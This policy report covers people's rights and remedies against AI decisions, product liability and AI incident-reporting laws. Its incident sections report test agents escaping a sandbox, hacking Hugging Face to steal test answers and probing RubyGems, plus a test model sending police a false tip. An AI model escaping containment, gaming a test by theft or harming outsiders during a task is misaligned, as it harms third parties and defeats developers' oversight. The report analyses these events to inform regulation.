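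UK data law gives people enforceable rights. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR in February 2026. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without meeting one of the old exceptions, though stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision, let her respond and contest it, and provide human intervention if she asks. These safeguards apply only if no human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision. Since June 2026, organisations have also had to have a process for data protection complaints and acknowledge each one within 30 days.

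South Korea's Framework Act on AI took effect on 22 January 2026. One of its basic principles is that people significantly affected by an AI system should be able to get a clear explanation of the main criteria behind its result, as far as this is technically and reasonably possible. Refusing to give an explanation does not in itself lead to a fine. The country's data protection law is firmer. Since March 2024, it has allowed people to refuse a fully automated decision or demand an explanation of it. But it excludes automated decisions by administrative agencies, including those about welfare claims.

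Brazil's pending AI bill, which the Senate approved in December 2024, would let people obtain an explanation of high-risk decisions, contest them and ask for human review. The country's data protection law already lets people request a review of a fully automated decision, but it doesn't require a human reviewer because the president vetoed that provision in 2019.

| Right | Who can use it | Against whom | Usable in December 2026? |
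|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person subject to a solely automated, significant decision | The organisation responsible for the decision | Yes |
| AI Act, Article 85 | Any person or organisation | Anyone who breaks the Act, by complaint to an authority | Yes, for rules already in application |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision based on a high-risk system harms | The deployer | Doubtful before December 2027 |
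| UK data law | A person subject to a significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The organisation responsible for the decision | Yes |
| UK contestability principle | Users and others affected | Nobody directly | No legal force |
| South Korea, AI law | A person whom AI significantly affects | The AI business | Yes, with weak enforcement |
| Brazil, AI bill | A person affected by a high-risk system | Its developer or deployer | No |

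### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Between 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax administration wrongly demanded that tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefits. A missing signature or a small unpaid contribution could cost a family the whole year's benefit, and many families owed tens of thousands of euros. About 70,000 parents had applied for compensation by 2025, and the government had recognised about 40,000 of them as victims.

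From 2013 the administration used a model to score applications for risk, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the model had treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials received no explanation of why an application had scored highly. The software was only part of the cause, because officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the administration read the law as requiring full repayment even for small errors. With a better model, fewer innocent parents would have gone through this process, but it would still have been unfair.

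The usual ways to challenge a decision failed. Parents who objected to the tax administration often waited months or years, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. In March 2017 an internal legal adviser warned that the administration had acted wrongly in one group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her superiors did not act on her advice. That August the national ombudsman published a critical report on a case involving about 230 parents and recommended compensation. The ombudsman could not enforce the recommendation, and most of the parents waited years for their money.

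The courts also failed parents. Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, accepted the tax administration's all-or-nothing reading of the law. A parent who had a lawyer and appealed on time to an independent judge could therefore still lose.

Pressure from several sides finally worked. A lawyer for some of the parents kept bringing cases, two members of parliament kept asking questions, and journalists published internal documents. In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law, and it also criticized parliament and the courts. The government promised each victim at least €30,000 and resigned in January 2021. The data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data, but not until December 2021.

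### One refusal in three countries

Suppose the woman with the fraud score gets her refusal letter in December 2026. The scoring system is a few years old, and an official signed the refusal after seeing the score.

In the Netherlands, she has six weeks to object, and the office must then reconsider the whole decision. If she loses, she can go to an administrative court. She can also use the GDPR to ask for her data and, if the official relied heavily on the score, for an explanation of it. The office has a month to answer and can extend this by two more months, so her deadline to object may pass before she has the evidence. To avoid missing it, she can file a brief objection straight away and add the reasons later. If the office refuses to explain, she can complain to the data protection authority. The AI Act will probably not help her yet.

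In the UK, she has a month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions to reconsider the decision. After that, she can appeal to an independent tribunal, which charges no fee and makes a new decision on the claim. The new data rights are less likely to help, because the department says its staff make the final decision on claims that its models flag. She would have to show that the official's involvement was not meaningful, which is hard for someone outside the department. She may well win her benefit at the tribunal without ever finding out about the score.

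Kenya has an AI strategy but no AI law, yet people there still have ways to challenge a harmful AI decision. The constitution guarantees fair administrative action, the country has an ombudsman, and the Data Protection Act of 2019 lets people ask an organisation to reconsider a solely automated decision. On paper, these protections are close to Europe's, but none of them come from the AI strategy. In a country with a strategy but no such general laws, a person could only ask the office that made the decision to reconsider it.

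Whether she can get help to use these rights matters more, because a new right to an explanation does little for someone who cannot reach a lawyer or a court. Edwards and Cram note that people must seek redress through the courts, ombudsmen and legal aid offices in each country, since no coordinated international route exists. They cite an estimate that 5.1 billion people lack meaningful access to justice.

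### How many companies set up a channel unprompted

*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) found evidence of an internal mechanism for employees to complain about AI at only 2.3% of 2,972 companies, or about 68. Roughly a quarter of those relied on a general whistleblowing channel. The data come from the AI Company Data Initiative, a project to record how companies govern AI. Because the 2.3% figure covers only complaints by employees, it does not show how many companies would listen to a customer or a rejected job applicant.

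The researchers mostly used a language model to search companies' public documents, and counted only what these explicitly stated. A company with a complaints form on its staff intranet could therefore count as having none. Analysts checked at least a tenth of the sample, and companies could correct their entries, but only 14 actively shared their practices. However, the sample favours large companies, which are more likely than small ones to have formal procedures. The true share among these firms is probably higher than 2.3%, but it would have to be many times higher before employees could expect to find such a channel.

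The closest figure for the public is that 16% of companies let users ask them to delete their data and stop processing it with AI. In Europe, including the UK, the share was 25%, which Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO attribute largely to the GDPR. The shares of companies in Europe with processes for employees' AI complaints were still below 5%.

### Do existing courts and ombudsmen suffice?

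The EU's legislators wrote in *Recital 170*, published by the European Commission, that Union and national law "already provide effective remedies" to people whom AI harms, and they also added a right to complain. There is a good case for their view. A benefits tribunal that decides a claim afresh does not have to understand the algorithm, only whether the claimant is entitled to the money. Existing bodies also have staff, procedures and legal powers, whereas a new AI ombudsman might spend its first years getting them.

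The objection is strongest where a person has a legal entitlement and an appeal body can review all the facts. It is weaker for a job applicant, who has no entitlement to the job and may never receive a decision to appeal. It also does not cover a person whose payments stop for months while officials investigate her because of a score. The Dutch parents were harmed even though they had access to the institutions on which the objection relies.

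A country with working courts and ombudsmen probably does not need separate ones for AI. It does need a duty to tell people when AI has helped make a decision about them, access to the records, and a body that can examine the whole system after a few complaints and order that its use stop. Few countries provide all three, but if ordinary law already does, a specialised AI ombudsman would mainly add convenience.

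### Harms that individual complaints do not reach

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people won their cases without changing the system. From 2015 to 2019 the government averaged people's annual income across the year and used the result to claim that it had overpaid their benefits. It raised unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. From 2017 members of an appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averaging did not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the scheme continued. The government abandoned the method in November 2019, days before the Federal Court declared one woman's debt unlawful in a test case.

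Many AI harms are spread even more thinly. If an AI system's biased estimate slightly raises a million people's insurance premiums, few of them will notice and almost nobody will find it worth suing. Collective claims help somewhat. Since 27 July 2026, consumer organisations in the EU have been able to bring representative actions over breaches of the AI Act. But these actions are only against businesses, so they would not have helped the Dutch parents against their tax administration.

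Complaints are close to useless against catastrophic harm. Before a model helps someone build a weapon, there is no victim to complain, and correcting a decision afterwards would not undo the harm. People outside a laboratory also rarely know that its testing was poor. According to PPC Land, the AI Office's form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the duties on general-purpose models. A member of the public who suspected that a developer had skipped its safety evaluation could not use the form to report it. An authority needs other sources of information about these dangers, such as the companies, their employees and its own tests.

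## Who compensates people harmed by AI?

Winning a complaint does not compensate a person for losses suffered before it was resolved. If the woman with the fraud score lost her flat while she waited for her benefit, she may have to sue for compensation. Few countries have special liability rules for AI, so her chances depend mostly on ordinary law.

### Fault and strict liability

Under fault-based liability, a claimant must prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused the damage she suffered. Under strict liability, a defendant can have to pay even if it took every reasonable care. For products, the claimant must usually prove that the product was defective, which roughly means less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused the damage.

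Suppose an app tells a man with diabetes to inject far too much insulin, and he spends a week in hospital. A small firm sells the app, which runs on a large developer's model, and a third company supplied the medical data. To prove fault, he has to show that one of them did something a careful company would not have done. The app firm has records of thousands of successful tests, and the developer's terms warn against medical use. Perhaps nobody can explain why the model produced that dose, and it may give the right one when his expert repeats the question.

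Under strict liability, the patient does not have to show which company was careless, but the app firm can still argue that he mistyped his blood sugar. A defect is also hard to prove when a system is usually right. An app that makes one serious error in a million may be safer than tired patients doing their own arithmetic, and a court would have to decide whether that one error makes it defective.

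### The EU's new product rules

The EU has rewritten its strict liability rules with such cases in mind. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) covers products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. It counts both on-device and cloud software as products and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. Lawyers had long disputed whether the 1985 directive it replaces covered software.

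The man with diabetes would first have to show a court that his claim is plausible, perhaps with a screenshot and his hospital records. The court could then order the app firm to disclose relevant evidence in a form he can understand, with protection for trade secrets. The court would presume that the app was defective if the firm did not comply, if the app had obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it had broken a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once he had established a defect, the court would presume that it caused any harm typical of such defects.

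Another presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The man then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal link to his injury, is likely. The firm can rebut this presumption, as it can the others. According to the recitals, machine learning is an example of such complexity, and a claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The presumption should help most in countries whose courts normally demand a high degree of probability. It may change little in Ireland, where civil claimants already need to show only that their case is more likely true than not.

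The presumption about safety rules has limited use for now. Until the AI Act's postponed high-risk duties apply, a claimant cannot rely on a company's failure to keep the logs that the Act will require, but can rely on breaches of older rules, such as those on medical devices.

The directive makes several companies in a long supply chain liable for the whole loss. If the defect lay in the model, the man could claim from the app firm as well as the model's developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, he can sue its importer or authorised representative. A company that sells another firm's AI agent under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer, as ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes.

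Manufacturers can still escape liability if they prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under their control. This defence could matter a great deal for AI, because a developer might use it for a behaviour that no known test would have revealed. But according to the recitals, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. Courts will have to reconcile the two, perhaps by asking whether the general type of failure was known. Countries may remove the defence, and Finland plans to continue excluding it, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

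### Harms the directive leaves out

Only people can claim, and only for some kinds of damage:

| Harm | Covered by the directive? | Other possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | Fault-based claim |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner used it only for work | Fault-based claim |
| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner used the data for work | Contract |
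| Lost money, without any of the above | No | Contract or national liability law |
| Discrimination or invasion of privacy | No | Equality law, GDPR |
| Losses of a business | No | Contract or national liability law |

The woman's refused benefit is a purely financial loss, so the directive does not help her even if the scoring software was badly defective. It also would not help a customer whose AI agent made a ruinous payment. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses its agent causes.

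The directive may not cover bad advice from a chatbot, because it covers software but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product when its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A chatbot's developer could argue that wrong medical advice is also just information. The injured user would reply that the software malfunctioned when it generated the advice. The user's argument seems stronger, but no court has yet applied the new directive to a chatbot's advice.

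### Which countries are ready

People can rely on a directive against a company only after their country has written it into national law. Reed Smith found that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done this by about August 2026. Slovakia followed, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026), and the new rules start on 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026).

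That makes at least five of the 27 member states. Wolf Theiss lists Austria, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Poland, Romania and Slovenia as unfinished in late November. The other sixteen were unfinished in August, but some may have passed laws since. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there will have to rely on the old rules or sue the state for being late. Judges must interpret the old rules in line with the directive as far as they can. Bulgaria's draft law would apply retroactively.

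Products that were on the market before 9 December stay under the old law everywhere, but an AI system comes under the new rules if an update or its own continued learning changes it substantially.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, where a claimant had proved carelessness, presume that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output. This would have made claims that national law already allowed, including some for financial loss, easier to prove, without making anyone strictly liable.

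The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect governments and parliament to agree. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive.

This leaves the woman with no special help in proving that the welfare office used her score carelessly. If the office broke data protection law, the GDPR entitles her to compensation, including for distress, but she has to prove the breach. Businesses have a similar problem, since the product rules exclude them.

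Another gap is harm from unreleased models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm. The new directive excuses a manufacturer that never placed its product on the EU market or put it into service there. A California laboratory could probably use that defence if its test model damaged a European's computer.

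The European Parliament debated the matter in October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Socialists wanted the withdrawn directive back, and the Green member Kim van Sparrentak wanted a liability law that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. But the Act is designed to prevent harm, and its fines do not go to victims.

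### The United States

American claimants rely mainly on state tort law, the rules on compensation for wrongful harm. It includes negligence, a form of fault, and strict liability for defective products. As in Europe, product claims seldom cover purely financial losses. Courts have disagreed over whether software is a product.

Some recent rulings favour claimants. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the judge's reasoning. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which the driver was using its Autopilot software, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million. Tesla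 contested the verdict. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected job applicant sue Workday, which supplied the screening software, as an agent of the employers that used it.

California has also closed off one excuse. Since January 2026, a defendant there cannot escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

Several members of Congress want federal liability rules for AI. The AI LEAD Act, which two senators from opposing parties introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers for defective design or inadequate warnings. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has since circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies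 whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. For now, an injured person's rights depend heavily on the state where she sues.

### When the damages exceed the company's assets

Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, but only up to the amount they can pay. For example, a developer with $20 billion in assets might be able to buy a $200 million safeguard that would halve the chance of an accident. The table compares two accidents, assuming that courts always make the developer pay for as much of the harm as it can.

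| | Large accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Chance without the safeguard | 1 in 20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Expected harm (chance × harm) | $500 million | $1 billion |
| Developer's expected payment | $500 million | $20 million |
| Expected harm the safeguard prevents | $250 million | $500 million |
| Developer's saving from the safeguard | $250 million | $10 million |

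For the large accident, the safeguard saves the developer more than it costs. For the catastrophe, the safeguard is worth $500 million to society but only $10 million to the developer. A developer that considered only its own finances would not buy it unless it had at least $400 billion in assets. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

Fault-based liability does not solve this problem, because even if buying the safeguard freed the developer from all liability, the developer would save only $20 million. The new EU directive forbids caps on liability, but bankruptcy still limits what a company pays. Real companies may behave better than this example suggests, because they also care about their reputation and survival, or worse, for instance by putting risky work into a subsidiary that owns very little.

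The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024: courts could award punitive damages for smaller accidents that revealed a risk of catastrophe. If the expected harm from a catastrophe was $1 billion, and the developer's model had a one in ten chance of causing a modest accident first, damages of $10 billion for that accident would charge the developer for the full expected harm while it could still pay. However, the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, and a judge would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened.

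### Insurance, funds and the state

Compulsory insurance works well for frequent, moderate harms. Most countries require it for cars, and the UK has adapted it to self-driving ones. Under a 2018 act, the insurer pays the victim when a self-driving car causes an accident and can then recover the money from the manufacturer. The victim does not have to work out whether the software failed. A country could require similar cover for medical AI or delivery robots even if it has no AI developers of its own.

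Insurers are less willing to cover general-purpose AI, because they have little data on how often it causes harm and one faulty model could produce thousands of claims at once. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Cover for catastrophes is even harder to get. In the example above, the developer would need about $400 billion of cover before lower premiums repaid the cost of the safeguard.

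The nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. In 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million from the government and capped the operators' liability. Congress later replaced most of the public money with an industry pool. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, every reactor's owner must contribute up to about $166 million. Together the insurance and the pool provide around $16 billion. If damages exceeded that amount, Congress would decide what to do.

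Japan made nuclear operators liable without limit but required them to hold only ¥120 billion of insurance or similar security. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has since passed ¥10 trillion, which the operator, TEPCO, could not have paid alone. Despite TEPCO's unlimited liability, the government had to step in after the disaster and set up a body to finance the compensation.

An AI pool would be harder to build than the American nuclear pool, which is backed by the operators of more than ninety reactors. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and if six of them each pledged $20 billion, they would raise $120 billion, well short of a trillion-dollar loss. Nuclear operators also need a licence and accept inspections, which prevent much of the harm that liability cannot. A state that promised to cover AI catastrophes without such controls would mainly relieve developers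 of a risk they had chosen to take.

Compensation funds can pay people who have nobody to sue. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, financed by a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose prevents. Claimants do not have to prove that a vaccine was defective. The new EU directive allows countries to set up funds for victims when the defendant is insolvent, preferably financed without public money, but Slovakia, for example, did not create one when it adopted the directive. A flat levy gives a careless developer no reason to improve, so a fund for AI should probably charge riskier companies more.

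### The cost to small and open-source developers

A large company can absorb a lawsuit that would bankrupt a start-up, so strict liability may favour the companies that already dominate AI. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, although this might not cover a company that releases a free model to promote its paid services. A company that builds exempt software into its product takes on the liability for it. Business customers of a small software firm can also agree not to recover from the firm any compensation they have paid out, but injured people can still sue the firm directly.

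Shifting liability to the company that uses an open model may also make it wary of models whose training it knows little about. Liability had a similar effect on medical implants around 1990, when suppliers of plastics faced lawsuits over implants that other companies had made. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo, in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), found that the increased risk to suppliers led to a large fall in new implant patents. This is some of the best evidence that liability can discourage innovation, and the implant supply chain was much like AI's.

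Businesses also complain of uncertainty. At a meeting in Brussels in March 2026, business leaders and lawyers warned that uneven national laws would increase litigation, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*. The European Justice Forum, an industry group, has requested guidance on the new presumptions. Such guidance would address part of this concern without weakening victims' rights.

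Van Sparrentak answers the wider objection by saying that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative. The comparison is fair for an app that recommends a dangerous dose, because without liability the patient would bear the losses from the company's experiment. It is less fair for a volunteer who publishes a free model that somebody else puts into a medical app, and the directive's exemption seems right in that case. For the largest developers, the catastrophe example suggests that the threat of damages may change their behaviour too little, rather than too much.

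## Who must report AI incidents, and who investigates them?

Complaints and lawsuits depend on somebody finding out that an AI system caused harm. The company that built or runs the system often finds out first but has a reason to keep quiet, because a frank account of the failure could help people sue it. An incident reporting duty requires the company to tell an authority anyway.

### Four parts of a reporting duty

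Schwab and colleagues treat a reporting duty as a chain of four elements:

- an addressee, the body that must receive the report
- a trigger, the event that makes a report due
- a deadline
- a consequence for failing to report

Suppose the firm whose app gave a man with diabetes the wrong insulin dose operates in a country where the law requires only that companies report serious AI incidents. If the law doesn't specify who receives reports, the firm might write to a ministry where nobody reads them. If it doesn't define "serious", the firm can decide that a week in hospital doesn't qualify. Without a deadline, the firm can wait until it has finished its own inquiry while other patients keep using the app. And if firms face no consequences for failing to report, its lawyers may well advise against reporting.

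The GDPR has all four elements for leaks of personal data. A company must normally notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a breach, and it risks a fine if it doesn't.

Schwab and colleagues argue that a company can never breach a duty to report if the duty has no deadline. This is slightly too strong, since a regulator can still argue that a six-month delay was unreasonable. But the company can dispute that, and a deadline set as a fixed number of days would avoid the dispute.

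Reporting laws also need to specify when the deadline starts. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of roughly two months, but a deadline that ran from discovery would have started only a few days before Anthropic told them. Most reporting laws count from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly has more time to report an incident than one that monitors them well.

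### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had switched off the filters that normally block such activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without internet access. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), agents running on the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to get online. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to.

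The agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing whose AI had attacked it. OpenAI identified its own models as the attackers five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The agents stole no customer data, according to the AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

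The breach is a useful test for reporting laws because it was alarming but did limited damage. It was also not an isolated event. Schwab and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These duties apply to all frontier developers, but the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation, only from those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

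The law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of them require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion.

The remaining category covers incidents in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think the breach might meet parts of this definition. The agents tried to pass a test with stolen answers, though they may simply have used every means available and hidden nothing. The test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Increased catastrophic risk is the hardest part to show,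 because the damage was small and far short of mass casualties.

California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said the governor should have signed his earlier, broader bill instead of vetoing it. OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

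Arnold and Llerena object that SB 53's definition gets the order of events wrong. A developer must establish that a model deceived it or became more dangerous before it owes a report, but an authority often needs a report to find this out. They would expand the definition to include any event that reveals unexpected capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or a failure of safety measures.

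A required report needs little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's records law, but state officials can share them with the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised annual summary.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report incidents to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act is stricter than California's law and sets a shorter deadline, but it copies California's definition of a critical safety incident, as does Illinois's SB 315. If a similar breach happened in January, the developer could plausibly decline to report it in any of the three states.

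### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has published a template for these reports and said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The law firm Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

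An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The list is broader than California's, but another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), notes that industry has widely criticised its vague terms. It isn't clear, for instance, whether a compromised server counts as serious harm to property. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, supplies some of the missing detail. Signatories have two days to make a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

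Article 73 sets similar deadlines for high-risk systems in the law itself. The provider must report to the national market surveillance authority as soon as it establishes a likely causal link between the system and the incident, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for widespread breaches or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first but must complete it later. Under Article 75(1a), which EU legislators added in July, reports on some systems go to the AI Office instead, with the same deadlines.

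Because the definition includes fundamental rights, Article 73 could help the woman with the fraud score. If the software discriminated unlawfully, its provider might have to report this to an authority, which could look at everyone the software had scored. But the provider probably won't have to do so until the postponed high-risk rules start in December 2027.

OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face breach. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it had to, but that companies may not have to report similar events in future. Much of the doubt comes from an exemption for research, testing and development on models that are not yet on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes from a closed test and attacks a real company.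 OpenAI presumably did not intend a real-world test, but Hugging Face was still attacked, and it would be odd if poor containment strengthened a developer's claim to the exemption.

OpenAI did not report every incident. In May its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software, and the public learned of this in September from independent security researchers. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. It also did not report that its agents had turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads "serious incident" fairly narrowly, which the wording allows.

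### India and South Korea

India's shortest reporting deadline comes from cybersecurity law. Companies must tell CERT-In, the national computer emergency response team, about listed kinds of cyber incident within six hours of noticing them. Schwab and colleagues found that Indian guidance now includes AI-assisted exploitation among the events that trigger this deadline. The deadline was set by a binding 2022 order. A company that ignores the order risks a fine, and its managers could face prison.

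Requiring victims to report attacks cannot replace a reporting duty on AI developers. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a company in India, that company would have had six hours to report the attack to CERT-In. It would not have known who was behind the attack, so its report would have described the damage but not the model, the test or the failed sandbox.

South Korea has a binding AI law, but its only provision for reporting AI incidents is in the voluntary 2026 AI guidelines for the financial sector. Under these guidelines, financial companies should report immediately to their supervisor when an AI incident that could grow into a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. The guidelines set no fixed deadline and no penalty. They would not have covered OpenAI, which is not a financial company. In July 2026 the government was consulting on a further notice for operators of the most powerful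 models, which might close part of this gap.

| Rule | Addressee | Trigger | Deadline | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | "Without undue delay" | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National market surveillance authority | Serious incident with a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
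| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Same definition as California | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| India, cyber-incident rules | CERT-In | Listed cyber incidents | 6 hours | Fine or prison |
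| South Korea, financial guidelines | Financial supervisor | AI incident that may become a systemic risk | "Immediately" | None |

California has all four elements, but its law did not require a report on the best-known AI incident of the year. The four-element test shows whether an authority could enforce a reporting duty, but not whether that duty covers the events that matter.

### Reporting duties in twenty jurisdictions

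Schwab and colleagues found 27 provisions across their twenty jurisdictions that impose or recommend some form of reporting on general-purpose AI. Nineteen state no consequence for failing to report, and only six set a deadline in hours or days. Three have both a deadline and a consequence: Articles 73 and 75(1a) of the AI Act, and a Brazilian resolution that gives the country's judiciary 72 hours to report problems with generative AI. Article 55 of the AI Act, which covers the largest models, is not one of the three because it sets no fixed deadline.

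Ten of the twenty jurisdictions in the survey have no reporting provisions of their own. France and Germany rely on EU law, while Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates have no reporting provisions at all. Those with more AI provisions overall do not seem more likely to cover reporting. The Emirates have 32 provisions in the survey's four areas but none on reporting, while three of Israel's eight concern reporting.

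Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the survey currently legally requires model developers to report incidents. The reporting duties fall on banks, online platforms, or public bodies that report to another part of the same state. Six of the provisions promise systems that do not operate yet, such as Kenya's reporting channel. The survey does not cover SB 53 or China's 2023 rules on generative AI. According to Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, the Chinese rules require companies to report illegal content to the government.

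Eight provisions use channels that governments had already built for reporting other problems, such as money laundering or cyber incidents. This is quick and cheap, and the regulator already knows the firms. However, these channels usually keep their original reporting triggers, so an AI failure that leaks no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment may not have to be reported, however much harm it does. Israel avoided part of this problem by instructing firms to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes or generative AI, which also lets officials find those reports later.

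No jurisdiction has a body responsible for comparing incident reports from different companies. If the same fault appeared in five companies' models, an authority might receive five reports and treat each as an isolated incident.

### Washington's requests and the House bill

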